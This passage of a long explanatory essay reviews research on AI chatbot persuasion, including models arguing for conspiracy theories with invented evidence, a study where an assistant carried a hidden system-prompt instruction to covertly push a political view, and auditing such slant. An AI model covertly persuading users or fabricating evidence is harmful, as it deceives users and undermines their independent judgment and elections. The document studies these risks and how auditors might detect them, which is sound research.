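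The Denver candidate gave voters information they lacked, and his opponents benefited too. A less scrupulous campaign could spread a selective story the same way. It would have much less control than the chatbot company, because it can't choose a message for each user, and the model may summarise its text or ignore it. Its rivals can also write for the same websites. Its text is therefore closer to a public message, and links between people who reason correctly don't change how persuasive a public message is.

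Links between users could still help such a campaign if users count the same information more than once. Suppose three friends ask three different chatbots about a candidate, and all three chatbots rely on the same Wikipedia article. When the friends compare answers, they find that competing companies' chatbots agree in different words. They may easily take this for three independent confirmations, although the campaign had to influence only one page.

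Collina and colleagues point out that the strategic actors in their model could also be the AI systems themselves, if training left them with goals that their developers did not intend.

### Language models tested as senders

To take the sender's role, a chatbot also has to be good at choosing information. Cheng and You tested this on 475 claims drawn from four collections of human arguments. One model argued for a claim, and another, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rise in support:

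| Model arguing for the claim | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

The larger models did better, and all of them gained far more over several rounds than from a single message. The result also depended heavily on the receiver. When the receiver was Mistral-7B, another small model, a single message from DeepSeek-R1 raised support by 1.48 points.

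Cheng and You also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to persuade, rewarding it for successful arguments. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. The training also raised its gain with Mistral-7B, a receiver it had not practised on, from 1.34 to 1.67.

To check that the receivers behaved sensibly, Cheng and You had 45 people judge 149 of the conversations. They found that the receiver changed its mind in a reasonable direction in 77% of first rounds and 85% of third rounds. This is some evidence that the conversations were realistic, but it doesn't show that the receiver reasoned correctly about a biased sender. The sender always argued for the claim. If the ratings roughly track beliefs, a receiver who allowed for this should not have moved towards the sender by more than a point on average, because correct posteriors average to the prior. The test therefore measures persuasiveness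 better than it measures Bayesian persuasion. The models are several generations old, so the scores probably understate what current models can do.

A follow-up is closer to the example of the prosecutor and the judge. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built persuasion games from the 1674 to 1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They used a language model to break each trial into pieces of evidence and label how strongly each piece pointed to guilt. The prosecution is the sender and the court is the receiver.

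The study also covers receivers who do not follow Bayes's rule, including a type that moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior. Suppose a judge with a prior of 0.3 moves halfway. The prosecutor's usual "guilty" report, which should bring her to 0.5, brings her only to 0.4, and she acquits everyone. To convince her, he needs a report that would bring a correct reasoner to 0.7. He can then mislead her about only 18% of innocent defendants, and his overall conviction rate is 43% instead of 60%. A sender who has practised only on perfect reasoners would not know to use this stronger report.

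Cheng and colleagues found that small models which trained against a variety of such receivers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models which trained only against correct reasoners. The advantage held even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini, a stronger model. This suggests that a company could prepare a chatbot for human errors without knowing exactly which errors its users make. But each game has a single receiver, so a model gets no practice in coordinating what it tells different people or in allowing for what they tell each other.

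## What people pass on after a persuasive chat

In Kerman and colleagues' theorem, a neighbour sees every message the sender sent, word for word. A chatbot user could forward the transcript, but she is more likely to sum up the conversation in a sentence or two, or never mention it. The effect on her friend depends on what she took from the chat and how much of that she repeats.

### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

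The chat itself can change her mind considerably. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved them than a chat with an AI about a non-political subject did:

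| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), one openly persuasive chat about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

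The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

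People were also poor at noticing false claims, which limits their ability to warn friends about them. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The friend hears far fewer than 37 claims, and from a layperson. The laypeople in the experiment moved strangers by only 4.7 points, even though they were paid to persuade. If one user in five argues the chatbot's case to one friend and does as well as those laypeople, the spillover averages about 0.9 points per user, or 7% of the direct effect. This estimate may be too low, because people can be unusually receptive to messages from someone they know. But the user has to speak up fairly soon, because the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again after a median of ten months.

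### Retelling keeps the claim and drops the caveat

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, measured what is lost when people repeat what they have heard. Their online experiments had more than 5,000 participants. Some listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They earned more if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. Other participants heard either an original forecast or a retelling, then stated their beliefs.

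The forecasts differed in what they predicted, such as a rise or a fall, and in how reliable they sounded. Retelling removed about 34% of the prediction's effect on what listeners thought the forecast said, but 91% of the difference between reliable and unreliable forecasts. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability at all, and even retellings as long as the original usually left it out.

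When Graeber and colleagues asked the speakers afterwards how reliable the forecast was, they remembered about as well as people who had just heard the original. The forecast's reliability hadn't come to mind while they were talking. A reminder on the recording screen to mention both the prediction and its reliability was enough to make the two losses equal.

A case built from dozens of facts therefore probably reaches a friend as a conclusion with a few reasons. That weakens the case, but the loss of reliability can also help a biased sender. Suppose a customer believes with probability 1/3 that some software is good, and knows that the maker's chatbot would praise it either way, so its praise leaves her belief at 1/3. Praise from an independent reviewer, who is four times as likely to praise good software as bad, would raise it to 2/3.

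Suppose her friend, who starts with the same belief, hears only that the software is supposed to be good. If he can't tell which source this came from, he may give it middling weight and treat it as twice as likely to be said of good software as of bad. His belief then rises to 1/2 whether the source was the reviewer or the chatbot, and he adopts the software. Retelling has made the reviewer less persuasive and the chatbot more persuasive. Unlike the judge, the friend doesn't know that he may need to discount what he hears.

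Graeber and colleagues studied forecasts, not AI chats, and their speakers relayed the message immediately and were paid for accuracy. People who mention a chat days later, with no such reward, probably leave out or distort more of its content.

What people learn from a chatbot may also be harder to pass on than what they find for themselves. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments in which 10,462 participants learned about a topic and then wrote advice on it. Those who learned from a language model's summary wrote sparser and less original advice than those who used ordinary web links, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. In one of the experiments, described in PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, both groups saw the same facts and the difference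 remained. But the models were summarising rather than arguing for a side, and a user who spends fifteen minutes defending her opinion against a chatbot may come away with more to say.

### Talking people into conspiracy theories and out of them

A user may also remember an argument but choose not to share it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured both what people believed after a chat and what they would be willing to post.

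The 3,996 participants, all American adults, each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To take part, they had to rate its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then chatted with a language model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated the theory again. In three of the four studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. Fact-checking showed that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

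| Model | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change in belief when debunking it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When told to promote a theory, a fifth model, GPT-5.2, argued against it in 62.5% of chats, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average.

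Except with GPT-5.2, truth had no consistent advantage unless the instructions required accuracy. But in the first study, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show. Promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it.

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promotion by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Costello and colleagues call this study exploratory because they did not preregister it separately. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of promotion chats in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began arguing against it while laying out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those chats. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect that the standard model had without the instruction.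 About 6% of its supporting claims were plainly false, compared with 23% without the instruction. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the prosecutor misleads the judge without lying.

The new beliefs were easy to reverse. In the first study, participants who had heard the case for a theory had a second chat in which another model rebutted the false claims one by one. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A well-informed friend might have a similar effect, but the correcting model had the whole transcript and responded within minutes, while a friend who hears only the conclusion doesn't know which claims to rebut.

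### What they were willing to post

In the fourth study, 1,272 people also imagined posting about their theory on social media. They wrote one post before the chat and one after, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Costello and colleagues counted someone as willing to post if that rating was above 50 on a 100-point scale.

After a debunking chat, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. Chats meant to promote the theory had much less of the intended effect. The share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points after chats with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. It fell by 20.8 points after chats with GPT-5.2, which had mostly argued against the theory. Even among chats in which the model followed its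 instructions, debunking changed people's willingness to post about three times as much as promotion did.

The two kinds of chat changed beliefs by similar amounts, so belief change doesn't explain this gap. Debunking changed what people would post even when it hadn't lowered their belief. Costello and colleagues suggest that people avoid sharing claims that might be false to protect their reputations. If they are right, the gap may be smaller for ordinary persuasion, such as when a chatbot persuades someone to support a ballot measure. People risk little by voicing that support, but they might lose friends by saying that the moon landing was faked.

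In Zhang's model of selective sharing, a person passes on a message if and only if it persuades her. The posts give that assumption limited support. The correlation between the change in a person's belief and the change in her posts was 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking, so many people changed their minds without changing what they would say. Nobody published the posts, for ethical reasons, and Costello and colleagues did not measure whether reading them would persuade anyone. People may also tell a partner at home something different from what they would post in public.

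Telling a friend is an action, and a chat that changes opinions doesn't necessarily lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the effects of AI conversations on attitudes were uncorrelated with their effects on behaviour, such as signing petitions. How much people said they had learned predicted how far their attitudes moved (a correlation of 0.85) but not whether they acted (−0.16). A chatbot can still get people to act. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, an AI that explained what a donation would achieve raised gifts to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Neither experiment tested whether people talked about the chat afterwards.

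### Warnings that only sometimes get through

Suppose people pass on warnings more readily than praise. The company's nine customers form four pairs, with one person on their own. The company ignores the pairs and keeps its rule for isolated customers, which misleads five randomly chosen people. A customer who reads "bad" warns her partner with some probability, and nobody passes on a "good" report.

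| Chance that a customer passes on a warning | Company's overall success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 25% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 36% |

If customers pass on just a quarter of their warnings, the company succeeds slightly less often than the 67% it would achieve with one public message. But a company that plans for the pairs still succeeds 89% of the time, however much partners tell each other.

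On the circle, the company needs the two neighbours who read "bad" to warn the customer on either side of them. If only half of those warnings arrive, the company misleads six people on average instead of five, and each customer is wrong in 60% of the bad cases instead of 50%. A customer who knows this and has seen no "bad" report puts the chance that the software is good at only 45%, so nobody adopts it, even if it is good. To restore customers' trust, the company has to use the pattern in 75% of the bad cases instead of 90%, which lowers its overall success from 93% to 83%.

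The encrypted messages behind the more general theorem would fare worse, because people don't repeat random digits to their friends, and the messages work only if neighbours see each other's digits exactly.

However, customers who hardly ever discuss their chats aren't protected, because they are nearly isolated and the company can get close to its full value without relying on the network.

### Rehearsing with a chatbot before a discussion

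In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection, first with a chatbot and then for about ten minutes with another person. The chatbot was built on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. One version opposed whatever the person argued, another agreed with it, and a third gave an argument on each side.

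After talking to the opposing chatbot, 59% of people changed their answer to the question, compared with 31% after the balanced chatbot and 33% after the agreeing one. Each group had fewer than 30 people, and only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Song and colleagues describe the changes as happening in the later discussion, but they recorded them right after the chatbot conversation, before that discussion began.

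The chatbot's manner of speaking was part of what people carried into the discussion. People who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with their human partner in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing one. The difference was statistically significant, but the test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats exchanges as independent even when they came from the same person.

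The partner was instructed to disagree at first, so the people whose views the chatbot had confirmed were more willing to agree with someone who challenged those views. If that holds outside the laboratory, a flattering chatbot could leave its users more certain of their opinions but less inclined to press them on friends. The study can't show what the friends would believe, because the discussion partner was a research assistant following a script.

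### Votes that spread through households

No published experiment appears to have measured the beliefs of people whose friends or household members talked with a persuasive AI. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) comes closest. It describes an experiment with 1,265 people that added a language model to human social networks and tested whether the people in them formed more accurate beliefs. This shows the effect of having an AI in the network, not the effect of one person's private chat on a friend who had no contact with the AI.

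Researchers have measured this kind of spillover in voting. In *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008), the political scientist David Nickerson studied households with two registered voters in Denver and Minneapolis. Canvassers asked whoever answered the door either to vote or, as a comparison, to recycle. The appeal to vote raised turnout by about 10 percentage points among the people who answered and by about 6 points among their housemates, who had not spoken to the canvasser. About 60% of the effect on the person who answered was therefore passed on to the housemate.

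The largest such experiment took place on Facebook on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, 2012). About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. One smaller group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw no reminder. According to public voting records, the reminder with pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the plain reminder had no detectable effect.

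A user's turnout rose by another 0.22 points for each close friend who saw the version with faces, which is 57% of the direct effect and close to Nickerson's figure. Most users had several close friends, so these small effects added up. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Nearly all the indirect effect came from close friends, who were likely to know each other in person.

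If the 60% rate applied to beliefs, a 13-point shift in a chatbot user would lead to a shift of almost 8 points in her partner. Paid laypeople who argued directly with strangers shifted them by 4.7 points. The voting studies give little reason to assume that a partner is that much more persuasive than a stranger, though it's possible.

A decision to vote is easier to pass on than an opinion about a policy. A housemate can see someone leaving to vote and go along without hearing an argument, so no facts get lost in retelling. Hardly anyone argues against voting, whereas a friend may already have reasons to oppose the policy. Social pressure, which Bayesian persuasion leaves out, may also account for some of the effect on turnout. The failure of Facebook's plain reminder fits this explanation.

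Nickerson's design would work for AI persuasion too. Researchers could randomly assign one member of each household to a persuasive or a neutral chat, then survey the other member a week later. The study would need a large sample. If the effect on the second person were one point on a 100-point scale, and opinions had a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for earlier answers, it would take about 3,500 households in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

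## Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued in secret

In most experiments on persuasive chatbots, researchers pay people to have the persuasive conversation. A company trying to influence its users secretly would have to wait for them to bring up the right subject, or raise it unprompted and risk discovery. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how well secret persuasion works when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

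### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own AI assistant, with features such as web search and voice, and invited almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. About 4,400 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning trips, to get them used to the assistant. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences.

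In August 2026, Velez and colleagues randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- 632 people kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive chat about basic income during the final survey.

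The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally when people discuss jobs, money or AI. It is also a policy AI companies might want to promote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a non-profit that studies it.

The hidden instruction was in the system prompt. It told the assistant to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, but only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as taxes or automation, and at most once per conversation.

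### Four in ten never encountered the subject

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across basic income at least once. When they tested the final instruction on 100 opening messages from earlier conversations, the assistant raised the subject in 30% of them when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against. During the study itself, it did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. The test messages may have been unusually well suited to the subject because the earlier weeks included paid tasks such as researching economic data.

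After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. This raised the share to 60% by the end of the study, which they estimate would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

The assistant had few openings and rarely used them. A classifier flagged a possible opening in about 18 conversations per participant on average, but the assistant mentioned basic income in just 11% of these. It usually stayed quiet because of an instruction that kept it from sounding pushy. Other political subjects would probably have given it even fewer openings, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%.

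### A tenth of the effect of one open conversation

The final survey measured support for basic income with three questions. The table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved people towards the side the chatbot argued:

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Votes in an imagined ballot on $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

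The covert effect is barely statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect. The true effect may therefore be close to zero, and even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation.

The comparison somewhat favours the overt chat, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while a covert remark might have been weeks old by the survey. Among people who had a conversation with an opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the covert effect was 0.099. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, so the figure is only suggestive. Because the covert effect was so small, Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect would have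 lasted.

### The people the chatbot reached

The figure of 0.034 is an intent-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone who had the covert assistant with everyone who didn't, whether or not the assistant ever argued its case to them. This comparison is fair because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Comparing people who heard the argument with people who didn't would have mixed the argument's effect with existing differences between people who like to discuss economics and people who don't.

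A company deciding whether to try covert persuasion would want the intent-to-treat figure, since it can't choose what its users talk about. The effect on people who encountered the remarks is a better measure of how persuasive the remarks themselves were. Suppose the average effect across 100 people is 0.034, but the assistant made its case to only 51 of them. If the other 49 didn't change, the 51 must have moved by about twice the average.

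The researchers' complier estimate uses this reasoning. The covert assistant increased by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side. This is less than 60% because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its side. Dividing the overall effect by 0.51 gives 0.068 standard deviations for the people reached. This assumes that the hidden instruction influenced people only through these conversations. If the more neutral mentions also changed some minds, 0.068 is too high.

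So reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the covert effect, but only to about a fifth of the overt chat's effect. The rest of the gap probably comes from how little the assistant said about basic income. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named the policy came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The people reached averaged fewer than three such conversations, so they probably read less about the policy over eight weeks than the overt group read in one sitting.

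To test whether more of these brief remarks would have persuaded people more, the researchers replayed each person's earlier conversations with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the assistant would have taken the opportunity to argue. The third of people with the highest counts went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the two groups would differ by only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little to detect with this many participants.

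An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy wasn't why the remarks were weak. For nine days in July, the assistant gave some participants a one-sided case that social media is good for mental health, without disclosing its aim, and gave others a balanced account. The researchers paid everyone to discuss social media, so the subject was sure to come up. The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared after nine weeks. An assistant with a hidden aim can therefore change opinions noticeably if the user spends a whole conversation on the subject.

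### When some receivers miss the message

The theorem about links assumes that every receiver gets a message and reads it. The experiment suggests that this may be the least realistic assumption for a chatbot with a covert political aim. Other AI persuaders also struggle to get attention. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites an American campaign that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and no more than a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

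Missed messages can reverse the effect of links between customers. Suppose each of the nine software customers has only a 60% chance of reading the company's report. A customer who misses it keeps her prior of 1/3 and doesn't adopt. If the customers are isolated, the company can no longer plan to mislead exactly five, because some of the five will probably not read their reports. Its best rule is to send all nine the same report. When that report is "good", there is a 73% chance that enough customers read it and adopt. The company's overall chance of success is 49%, compared with 93% when everyone reads.

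If all nine customers see every report that any of them reads, a report will almost certainly reach everyone, because only one of them has to read it. The company then succeeds 67% of the time. Linking everyone raises its chance of success by 18 percentage points here, although it was the worst case for the company when nobody missed a message.

This depends on links that pass on the whole report. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about a household budget is unlikely to be passed on in full. Velez and colleagues did not survey participants' friends or families, so their experiment can't show whether any of the covert effect spread. As an illustration, each user would have to pass on the full effect to nearly ten other people for the total to equal the effect of one overt conversation on one person. If a user influenced one housemate at the 60% rate that David Nickerson found for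 voting, the housemate's views would move by 0.02 standard deviations.

### What users noticed

The final survey also asked whether the assistant felt biased, whether it seemed to be trying to persuade, and whether people would recommend it or keep using it. The table compares the covert group with people who had the ordinary assistant throughout:

| Statement about the assistant | Difference on a five-point scale |
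|---|---|
| It was trying to persuade me | +0.13 |
| It felt biased | +0.12 |
| I would recommend it to a friend | −0.13 |
| I would keep using it | −0.14 |

All four differences are small and only just statistically significant. The researchers did not ask people in the survey what they thought the assistant was promoting, so some may have sensed a slant without knowing its subject. Neither their trust in the assistant nor the number of messages they sent fell. But the researchers paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which gave even suspicious users a reason to stay, whereas a company's customers could switch to a rival.

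The overt chat was about ten times as persuasive as the covert assistant, and it raised people's sense that someone was trying to persuade them by about twelve times as much. A company that chose secrecy would therefore give up persuasion roughly in proportion to the suspicion it avoided. The researchers also took opening messages that the covert assistant had answered by naming basic income, and generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction. A model that predicts which replies people prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs. This suggests that pushing harder would make the assistant less pleasant to use as well as easier to detect.

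Covert persuasion can go unnoticed when the user has already raised the relevant subject. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a shopping chatbot told to conceal its persuasion had a persuasion rate of 40.7%, about 20 points lower than without that instruction. Fewer than one in ten shoppers could identify the products it was promoting. Users come to a shopping assistant for product advice, so it can promote products without waiting for the subject to come up.

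Noticing manipulation does not always protect people from it. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which users who recognised a manipulative design still reported it had influenced them.

### How often people discuss elections with a chatbot

A chatbot would have the best chance of influencing a vote when a user asks about that vote. Only 0.74% of conversations on the researchers' platform during the eight weeks were about the 2026 midterm elections, even though participants were more politically engaged than the average voter.

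Figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, are similarly low until the election itself. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day:

| Subject of the conversation | Last week of September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
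| Politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |

At the September rate, someone who talks to Claude ten times a week would discuss an election about once every 20 weeks. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 25 of the 250,000. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which used Anthropic's data from April and May, found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. It also estimated that a state's primary election raised the share of political conversations there by about 20%.

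A small share of conversations can still involve many people. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) reported that some voters were asking chatbots to research their ballots.

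The averages also obscure the contests in which a covert persuader would have the most influence. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide when the contest was a judicial race or ballot measure. Voters often know little about these contests, and they ask shortly before voting, when even a short-lived effect may be enough. Conversations about elections were roughly ten times as common on Election Day as in late September. The eight-week experiment had no such surge at the end, so it provides little evidence about a company that saves its persuasion for the last day.

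### Auditing what chatbots tell people

A covert persuader's arguments have to appear in replies that somebody can read. Velez and colleagues therefore argue that independent auditors could catch it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for more political answers. The hidden instruction barely changed attitudes, but its effect was clear in the chat logs, where the covert assistant argued its assigned side about 1.2 times per participant, compared with 0.01 times for the ordinary one.

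An auditor can't read other people's chats, but can send the assistant messages that give it an opening to raise the subject. If the assistant responds by arguing for its hidden position 23% of the time, as it did when the researchers tested the instruction to argue against basic income, ten such messages would have a 93% chance of drawing out at least one such argument.

This gets harder when a chatbot adapts to each user. Many audits query the model directly through a programming interface, which bypasses the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. In the last days before the midterms, each participant's own account sent ChatGPT the same election questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated the answers for partisan slant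 without information about which setting had produced them.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, as ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary. They don't suggest that OpenAI was pursuing a political aim, since Democrats and Republicans got answers that leaned in opposite directions. But they show that two people can get slightly different political information from the same chatbot, and that an audit from a blank account would miss the difference.

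An audit of real accounts would be especially effective against a company that coordinates private messages, as in the vote with 1,001 users, because such a company usually misleads only about half of its users about a bad measure. If an auditor collected answers from ten random accounts, the chance that all ten agreed would be about 0.2%. Publishing the contradictory answers before the vote would have the same effect as linking all the users. A company that gave everyone the same slanted answer would pass this test, so an auditor would also need to compare its answers with older ones or with those of other chatbots.

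### Small effects and close elections

Velez and colleagues point out that a real company could have a larger or smaller effect than they found. People change their minds about basic income fairly easily, and the researchers paid participants to keep chatting and then steered them towards economic topics. They would expect an even smaller effect on a subject such as abortion, or in a prominent election.

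On the other hand, the researchers kept the instruction mild and did not train the models to be more persuasive. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and they had used the assistant for only about four weeks before the persuasion began. A company could spend years earning its users' trust. It could also favour one side on many issues at once, although this would give auditors more to find.

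The assistant argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, whereas a real company would probably want to move everyone the same way. The covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations for opponents and 0.022 for supporters. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data. They think the difference may have arisen because arguments for the policy were easier to work into the assistant's replies.

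A small effect could decide a close election. In the vote with 1,001 users, a shift of one percentage point would add about ten votes, so it would change the outcome only if the measure would otherwise fall short by ten votes or fewer. If only one voter in five used the chatbot, the shift would add about two votes. The one-point estimate is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. A company that tried this could not count on winning, and might not be able to tell afterwards whether it had made any difference.

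## Grok answering in public on X

Users of most chatbots see only their own conversations. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers questions in public on Musk's social media platform X, where anyone reading a thread can see its answers to other people. Among widely used AI systems, Grok is probably the closest match to the setting of Kerman and colleagues' theorem, in which people see their neighbours' messages in full. Readers see the answer itself rather than someone's retelling of it, so they also see its caveats.

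### A question under someone else's post

To call on Grok, a user tags it in a post, often with just "@grok is this true?", and the answer appears in the same thread. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers a sample of 169,137 questions and Grok's replies, from the start of the service in March 2025 to the end of May. Users asked about 80% of the questions in threads that began with another post. They wanted information in 36.6% of cases and asked Grok to verify a claim in 17.8%. In another 12.5%, they were debating, and either challenged a view or looked for arguments to support their own. Politics was the most common subject.

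In the sample, 76.8% of users asked Grok only one question. The true share is probably lower, because the sample may include only one question from someone who asked several.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers only fact-checking, and includes Perplexity, a rival chatbot that X users could tag in the same way. The September 2026 version reports 1,555,275 English-language requests to the two chatbots between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

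People have kept asking Grok to check claims on X. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) used a 10% sample of posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok whether something was true or correct. The sample contained 47,899 posts, which implies nearly half a million in two months. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, compared with 2.7 minutes in the 2025 sample. By October 2026, X was restricting Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

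### How many people see a reply

The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes, reposts or answers. A view means only that the reply appeared on someone's screen, and some of the 44 may have come from the person who asked. People post most questions deep in existing threads, and casual readers rarely read that far.

A few replies reach many people, which the median doesn't show. In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) analysed 182,707 threads from March to October 2025 and found that Grok's replies averaged 39 likes, even though the typical reply in the other sample had none. Within the same thread, however, Grok's posts got about 8% fewer likes and 37% fewer replies than posts by humans.

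Migliarini and colleagues also mapped who replied to whom. In most threads, people who exchanged posts with the same person did not exchange posts with each other. Some small groups, usually of fewer than 20 people, were much more tightly connected. A typical thread is therefore more like a few strangers reading the same notice than like the circle of nine customers, where everyone has lasting links to particular neighbours.

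These numbers limit how many people can compare Grok's answers. Suppose a million people are about to vote on a measure, and Grok posts 20,000 replies about it, each seen by 44 randomly chosen voters. About 41% of the voters would see no reply, 37% would see exactly one, and 22% would see two or more. Only this last group could notice if Grok had told people different things.

But a company that gives everyone the same slanted answer benefits from onlookers, because each answer also reaches dozens of people who never asked. Links between customers helped the software company in the same way when some customers didn't read their reports.

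### Why one answer suits the company better than many

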